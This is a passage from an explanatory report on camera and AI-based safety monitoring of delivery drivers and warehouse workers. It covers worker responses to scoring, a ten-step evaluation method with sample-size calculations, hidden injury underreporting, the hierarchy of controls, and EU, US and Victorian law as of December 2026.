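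Other lawsuits concern privacy. The camera company Lytx agreed to pay $4.25 million to truck drivers who accused it of collecting face scans in violation of an Illinois law, but it did not admit wrongdoing (FreightWaves, *Drivers settle class action with Lytx over in-cab surveillance, data gathering*). A judge gave final approval in July 2025 (CDLLife, *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit*). In a similar case against Netradyne, a driver says the employer explained the cameras only as a way to reduce the cost of lawsuits over crashes (*Netradyne Hit with Privacy Class Action Over In-Vehicle Driver Facial Scans*). These cases depend on whether drivers gave informed consent, so a court can decide them without testing whether the cameras are accurate or prevent crashes.

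### Four motives behind the responses

Workers' explanations for what they do fall roughly into four motives, which have different effects on the score and on safety:

| Motive | Example | Effect on the score | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false penalties | Stopping twice at a blind junction | Improves | Little change, at some cost in time |
| Protecting pay | Fastening seat belts only when an event would cost money | Improves | Depends on what the camera misses |
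| Keeping dignity | Covering a lens, or setting off an alarm on purpose | Improves or worsens | Loses warnings and adds noise |
| Real improvement | Leaving a longer gap after coaching | Improves | Improves |

A driver might cover a camera to stop being wrongly flagged, to protect a bonus or to avoid being filmed all day, and the blank footage would not show which. A manager who assumes every driver who covers a camera is hiding bad driving will therefore sometimes punish someone who was reacting to a fault in the system.

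People who want to avoid false penalties are often asking for a more accurate system, and so are truck drivers who want less sensitive triggers. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, describes an ATRI survey of 2,100 truck drivers. When ATRI asked how to make driver-facing cameras more acceptable, just over 9% of the drivers suggested that only significant events should trigger a recording.

Pay can encourage unsafe behaviour even when the monitoring system detects it correctly. Buckling and unbuckling dozens of times in a single neighbourhood slows Amazon's drivers down, but their quota rewards speed. Nearly 7% of the truck drivers feared that employers would use footage to punish them or cut their bonuses. These drivers were open to coaching if there was no penalty for behaviour that had not led to an incident. Coaching without a penalty removes much of the reason to manipulate the event count,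 but drivers paid by the mile still have a reason to hurry.

Some workers resist even a camera that treats them fairly, partly because they find it undignified. In an ATRI survey, truck drivers who already had driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval score of 2.6 out of 10. They rated the protection of their privacy at 1.86 for cameras that record only around an event and 1.58 for those that record continuously. Some women reported voyeurism, comments about their appearance and sexual harassment from staff who reviewed the footage. ATRI belongs to a trade association whose members buy these cameras, so it had little reason to exaggerate the hostility. The scores measure drivers' opinions of the cameras, not whether the cameras prevent crashes.

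In FM magazine's *How AI is changing the way companies watch workers*, Oliver Kayas, a lecturer at Liverpool Business School, describes a company that installed smart cameras to detect safety violations, such as a missing helmet, and sound a warning. Workers resented the intrusion, and many set off the system on purpose. This is the reverse of gaming, since it makes the safety record look worse. If a worker takes off a helmet to annoy the camera, the violation is real, but it is better evidence of the worker's anger than of the site's usual safety. Kayas gives no figures and does not name the company, so the case shows only that such a reaction can happen.

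Some reports also describe real improvement. The truck drivers' approval was 87% higher where companies used footage for coaching, training and improving their safety programmes than where they used it for none of these. If the lower group's average was 2 out of 10, the higher group's would be about 3.7, still unfavourable. Companies that coach well may also treat drivers better in other ways, so the coaching may not account for the whole difference. Drivers who had been through a lawsuit in which driver-facing footage played a part had a more positive opinion of the cameras.

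In the University of Arkansas study that Walton College summarises, researchers interviewed 25 managers and followed up with drivers. Rajiv Sabherwal, one of the researchers, says that video moves a safety conversation "from debate to diagnosis", because the driver and the manager can watch what happened instead of arguing about it. The researchers also found that drivers avoid systems that seem intrusive or out of touch with real road conditions. This evidence has its own bias, because managers know only about the avoidance they discover and have a reason to credit their own coaching.

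The same researchers warn about drivers who trust the technology too much. Constant alerts can make drivers numb even to the ones that matter. Others may gradually leave their judgement to the system and lose some of their skill. For example, a driver who relies on the following-distance alert might stop judging the gap and have no warning when low sun blinds the camera. That driver may have an excellent score without trying to cheat.

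## How to judge whether a monitoring system makes work safer

A careful driver, a lucky driver and a driver who has learned what triggers the system can all get the same score, so an overseer needs evidence from outside the scoring system. The ten steps below use a fictional delivery company that has 24 depots with 100 drivers each and plans to install cameras that log distraction. The first five steps have to come before any driver gets a score, because they collect evidence that nobody can collect afterwards.

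### Before anyone gets a score

1. State the goal as a harm that someone can count. "Safer driving" is too vague. "Injuries that need more than first aid, per 100 drivers per year" works, because an auditor could count them from clinic and insurance records. The count must not come from the cameras because, as with the US truck logs, a system's own records can improve while crashes do not fall.

2. Write down the proxy and its path to that harm. Here the camera logs a glance, a supervisor talks to the driver, the driver looks away less often, and fewer people get hurt. Any of these links can fail, so each needs its own check. NIOSH advises employers to identify what contributed to past incidents before they choose a system, and the same records put a ceiling on the benefit. Suppose the company had 72 injuries last year, of which 40 came from lifting parcels, 20 from slips and falls, 6 from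 distracted driving and 6 from other causes. A perfect distraction camera could then prevent at most one injury in twelve.

3. Record a baseline. The cameras run for perhaps three months with no scores, alerts or coaching. Drivers should know about the cameras from the start, so that their first reaction to being filmed falls in the baseline and doesn't look like an effect of the scores. The injury records should go back at least three years, so that one unusually bad year doesn't distort the comparison.

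4. Roll out in stages, with comparison sites. The company draws lots, and eight depots start in January, eight in July and eight the following January. The depots still waiting show what would have happened without scoring, as the control sites did in the NIOSH trial. Drawing lots stops the keenest managers from going first, and since every depot gets the system eventually, managers may accept the delay more readily than a permanent control group.

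5. Set in advance the result that would end the programme, and name the person who will make the decision. After paying for 2,400 cameras, managers will always be able to find some figure that has improved. The company could agree to stop scoring if, after the first year, fewer than half of the logged events are real, or drivers at the scored depots are no less distracted than at the waiting ones. It should also fix the date of the test. If it checks at five evenly spaced dates and acts on the first statistically significant result, its chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

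### While the system runs

6. Fix the thresholds, or log every change. The NIOSH researchers took a separate stream of clips at a fixed threshold for this reason. Software updates need the same care. When the vendor changes the model, the company can ask it to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 clips. If the old one logs 60 events and the new one 45, the next chart will show a 25% improvement that has nothing to do with driving.

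7. Review random footage as well as triggered events. Triggered events reveal false alarms but never the events that the camera missed. If reviewers watch 1,000 random moments and see a phone in the driver's hand in 24 of them, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 3.3%. That is precise enough to notice a large change across many depots, but useless for judging one driver. Reviewers should not know which depots are being scored. They will also be watching people who did nothing to trigger the camera, so the company should remove names and keep these clips out of personnel files.

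8. Count missing and obstructed footage. If reviewers can see only 900 of the 1,000 moments and 27 of those show distraction, the true share could be anything from 2.7% to 12.7%. The company should compare the number of unusable hours at each depot before and after scoring starts. A rise is a warning sign, though it may come from a loose bracket as well as from a covered lens.

9. Measure the risks that the camera doesn't score, along with stress and staff turnover. Drivers can say where they would save time if they had to, perhaps by running to doorsteps or skipping breaks, and those are the injuries to watch. An anonymous survey can ask the same questions about stress at scored and waiting depots. The Legislative Assembly Economy and Infrastructure Committee's *Inquiry into workplace surveillance*, a 2025 report from the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria, links monitoring that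 employees find intrusive to higher turnover. Turnover also changes the average score. A depot where 80 drivers score 90 and 20 score 70 averages 86. If the 20 leave and their replacements score 90, the average rises by four points although no driver has improved. That is a gain in safety if the 20 were dangerous, but not if they simply had the hardest routes.

10. Give workers a working appeal, and count the overturned events. The driver needs to see the clip, and the person who hears the appeal needs the power to cancel the event. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later had their names cleared. But the overturn rate is not the error rate. If drivers appeal 50 of 1,000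 events and win 30, at least 3% of the events were wrong, and the true figure could be far higher because nobody checked the other 950. A random check of those would settle it. Amazon's van drivers described appeals as futile, so a fall in appeals may mean only that drivers have given up.

### How many workers it takes to prove a benefit

At the invented company, 3 in every 100 drivers are injured each year. Suppose the cameras really cut that by 20%, to 2.4. Trials are usually designed to have 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They also usually use a two-sided 5% test, which means that if the cameras do nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction.

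The number of worker-years needed in each group is approximately:

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly injury rates per worker without and with cameras. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the points on the bell curve for a 5% significance test and 80% power. With rates of 0.03 and 0.024, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.054 ÷ 0.000036, or about 11,800 worker-years in each group.

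| True fall in injuries | Worker-years needed in each group | Time needed with 1,200 drivers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 16 months |
| 30% | 4,900 | 4 years |
| 20% | 11,800 | 10 years |
| 10% | 49,700 | 41 years |

Even if the company's cameras prevented every distraction injury, one in twelve of the total, it would need about 60 years to prove it.

A single site has too few injuries to show reliably whether a monitoring system makes work safer. Suppose two similar warehouses have 500 workers each, and one has cameras that cut injuries by a fifth. In a year, the warehouse with cameras should have about 12 injuries and the other 15. The difference would be statistically significant only about one time in 12, and about one time in four the warehouse with cameras would record more injuries than the other.

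The formula also assumes that all sites are equally dangerous apart from any effect of the cameras. If the sites' true injury rates vary with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the average, a one-year comparison of 500-worker sites needs about 44 sites in each group instead of 24. Comparing each site with its own baseline would reduce the number of extra sites needed.

An inconclusive result doesn't show that the cameras failed. If the delivery company compared two groups of 1,200 drivers for a year and counted 36 injuries in the group without cameras and 29 in the group with them, the data would fit anything from a halving of injuries to a rise of about 30%. The company should report that range alongside the 19% fall.

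Employers can get past this limit by pooling results. A trade association, insurer or regulator can combine data from hundreds of sites, provided they all define an injury the same way and the pool includes the sites that stopped using the system. Public evidence of this kind is scarce. In *Monitoring Employees’ Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, a University of Melbourne report, Ballot Jones looked at eight such products, including fatigue cameras and caps that read brain activity. Jones notes that the effectiveness of at least some has not been comprehensively established.

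The alternative is a validated leading indicator. If near misses between vans and pedestrians happened ten times as often as injuries, detecting a 20% fall in them would take about 1,200 worker-years in each group, which the company has in one year. Validation is harder, because it requires showing, with a sample large enough to count injuries, that injuries also fall when a scheme like this one reduces near misses. Showing that drivers with more near misses have more injuries is not enough. The random footage in step 7 is a good place to count near misses, because drivers can't easily lower the count by learning the triggers.

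### Injuries that nobody reports

More data reduces the role of luck but does not correct for unreported injuries. Suppose two groups each work 11,800 worker-years and each have 354 injuries, so the cameras prevented none. If one in five injured workers at the scored sites does not report the injury, there will be 283 recorded injuries at those sites and 354 at the others. The scored sites will appear to have 20% fewer injuries, a difference that easily passes the significance test.

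Monitoring gives workers new reasons not to report injuries. A report may prompt a manager to pull footage that might show the worker breaking a rule, and a crew that stands to lose a bonus may press a colleague with a sprained wrist to keep quiet. US rules forbid employers to punish workers for reporting injuries, but workers who fear punishment may not trust the rules to protect them. Employers also have reasons to underreport. In the US they must record injuries that need more than first aid, so a site clinic can keep an injury out of the figures by giving only bandages and ice packs.

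Monitoring can also make recorded injuries rise while actual injuries decrease, because a camera may record a fall that the worker wouldn't have reported.

One check is to compare minor injuries with severe ones, because a worker can hide a sore back but not an amputated finger. If minor injuries fall by 40% while fractures and hospital admissions stay level, reporting has probably changed. Severe injuries are rare, so this check works best on pooled data. A second check is an anonymous survey that asks workers whether they were hurt in the past year and whether they reported it. If the share of injured workers who reported drops from 80% to 64%, recorded injuries fall by 20% even when just as many people are hurt. A third check is to compare recorded injuries with insurance claims, though a worker who hides an injury from the employer may not claim for it either.

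The simplest protection is to leave injury reports out of every score and bonus.

### Coaching, pay and discipline

NIOSH's employer guide recommends coaching, and also suggests small rewards or a team party when drivers reach a goal, and competitions between teams for the highest score. NIOSH's trial tested the coaching but not the rewards. The guide's two sample goals show why the choice of measure matters. Zero trips without a buckled seat belt is hard to reach without being safer, while a 50% cut in harsh braking within a year is much easier to game. A party is a weak incentive, so it probably does little harm. A competition could do more harm, because the depot with the easiest routes has an advantage and the others may look for shortcuts.

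The strongest case for discipline is a driver who keeps filming videos while driving at 60 mph after three coaching sessions. An employer who knows this and does nothing puts other people's lives at risk. Drivers may also take coaching less seriously if ignoring it has no consequences.

The Victorian committee found that monitoring tied to performance measures or disciplinary processes creates stress and can push employees towards taking safety risks. It based this finding largely on submissions, hearings and existing research. It asked large employers and companies to take part, but only one made its own submission and none came to a hearing, though industry groups did. The field trials don't show whether penalties have these effects, because none compared coaching alone with coaching plus a penalty.

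Until one does, coaching is the safer default because it has better evidence behind it and gives workers less reason to game the score. Companies can reserve discipline for a specific act that is dangerous in itself and that a person has confirmed on video, such as holding a phone at speed. The score alone should never trigger it. A company that disagrees could test this during its staged rollout by paying a bonus at half the depots and comparing the random footage from both groups.

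Whatever the company decides, it has to stick to it for the length of the trial. Ballot Jones argues that safety tools are especially open to function creep, where data collected for one purpose is used for another. Few people object to a safety device, and its data is easy to reuse. One fatigue-monitoring cap also records the worker's location. If managers start using the clips in month six to find slow drivers, the company is no longer testing the system it approved.

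### Fixing the hazard instead of watching the worker

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The most reliable measures, near the top, remove or contain the danger, while those near the bottom depend on people behaving correctly every time.

| Level | Forklifts and people on foot | Vans reversing at a depot |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Move pallets by conveyor | Build drive-through loading bays |
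| Substitute something safer | Use slower, lighter trucks | Use smaller vans with a better view |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between the lanes | Fit sensors that brake automatically |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, score them by camera | Train drivers, score them by camera |
| Protective equipment | High-visibility vests | High-visibility vests |

Scoring workers is an administrative control, the second-lowest level in the hierarchy of controls. A physical barrier protects a new temp, a visitor and a tired worker at 4 a.m. equally well, and workers can't improve their scores by walking around it. It also doesn't divert their attention from other risks, the problem that caused the harm in the van driver model.

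Employers can't always use the higher levels. A delivery company doesn't own the roads, a conveyor may cost more than a small warehouse earns, and no barrier keeps a driver awake. But a higher level is often available, as it is for fatigue. Ballot Jones describes Readi, a product that predicts a worker's fatigue from the work schedule, basic personal details and sometimes a sleep survey. Its maker says this is almost as effective as its wearable device. If a schedule predicts fatigue that well, the employer can change the schedule without filming anyone.

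Cameras can help with the higher levels if managers use them to find hazards, as the Irish shipping group did with its cranes. An overseer can check this by asking what the company did after each cluster of events. If 500 alerts at one junction led to 500 conversations with drivers but no change to the route, the company is using the system only to correct people.

This ranking has some legal force in the EU, where the 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires employers to combat risks at source and to put collective protection ahead of individual protection.

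### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the laws below makes an employer prove that a monitoring system reduces injuries. Most require notice, consent or an internal assessment.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Must the employer show that monitoring reduces harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 | Accuracy, human oversight, notice to workers | No |
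| EU data protection law (GDPR), impact assessment | In force | Assess whether monitoring is necessary and proportionate | Indirectly |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Four of 27 countries met the deadline | State the aim, assess the system's own risks, answer appeals | No |
| US state laws on warehouse quotas | In force in California and several other states | Disclose quotas, and set none that prevent breaks or safety compliance | No |
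| US state laws on cameras and biometrics | In force, but they vary | Notice and often consent | No |
| Victorian committee's proposal | Not law | Prove that monitoring is reasonable, necessary and proportionate | Closest to yes |

The EU AI Act classes many workplace systems as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. A fleet could therefore install cameras in 2027 and stay outside the rules for years, although if the vendor often updates its models, one of those updates may count as a substantial modification. Not every AI system used in employment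 is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires vendors to declare how accurate a system is and employers to inform workers and their representatives before using it. Once these duties apply, they will improve the evidence on detection more than the evidence on safety, because a helmet detector could meet every accuracy requirement on a site where injuries are rising.

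Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover drowsiness cameras. The exception gives employers who want to monitor workers' moods a reason to claim that the purpose is safety.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes furthest on several steps of the procedure. It covers companies that organise work through apps or websites, such as food-delivery platforms, but not ordinary employers that use dashcams. Platforms must tell workers the aim of the monitoring and how it works. At least every two years, they must evaluate with workers' representatives how automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to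 prevent a repeat, including switching the system off if necessary. Platforms must also explain decisions, and must answer requests for review within two weeks. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate whether the monitoring itself creates risks of accidents, stress or physical strain for employed workers, which is similar to step 9. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the workers' representatives examine a new system, as long as the cost is proportionate. But a platform that says its aim is safety doesn't have to show that it has made work safer.

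Few workers can use these rights yet. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for adopting national laws, according to Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted laws by the day before, and say that eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. EU directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so workers elsewhere must wait or rely on other rules.

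The main relevant law is the GDPR. Employers whose monitoring poses a high risk to workers' rights must assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and it is hard to argue that a camera is necessary for safety if it doesn't improve safety. Regulators could use this requirement to ask for evidence of effectiveness. In August, Dutch regulators issued the biggest recent penalty, fining Uber €825 million, but that was for firing drivers through automated systems rather than for unnecessary monitoring.

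US law varies by state. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. These laws address the problem Amazon's warehouse workers described, where keeping up the rate takes priority over working safely. A picker who skips a two-person lift to keep up has evidence against the quota. But the laws don't require employers to test whether the quota or the scanner affects injuries. For vehicle cameras, *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026) describes a patchwork of state wiretap, biometric and notice laws, under which notice and consent are crucial. A fleet can satisfy all of these laws with a signed form, even if its cameras don't prevent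 any crashes.

The Victorian committee found that workers cannot genuinely consent to monitoring if they may lose their jobs for refusing. Instead of relying on consent, it recommended a law requiring employers to prove, through a risk assessment, that any surveillance is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate" to a stated legitimate objective. Employers would also have to give 14 days' written notice, consult workers before introducing or changing a system, and have a person review automated decisions that could significantly affect them. An employer could still try to satisfy the main test with a vendor's brochure, so the test's value would depend on what evidence the regulator accepted.

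In November 2025 the Victorian Government (2025) supported the main recommendation in principle but passed no law. The following July it proposed narrower measures, including a ban on using biometrics to read workers' emotions, according to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). Labor lost the election that November. The new premier, Jess Wilson, sat on the inquiry's committee. On her first day she dropped Labor's work-from-home bill, according to Information Age's *Victorians lose right to work from home* (2026), but it is unclear what she will do about surveillance.

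New South Wales introduced legislation in late 2025 that targets automated systems for allocating work and lets unions investigate them. A union testing a safety claim could start by asking for the baseline, the log of threshold changes and the number of overturned events.
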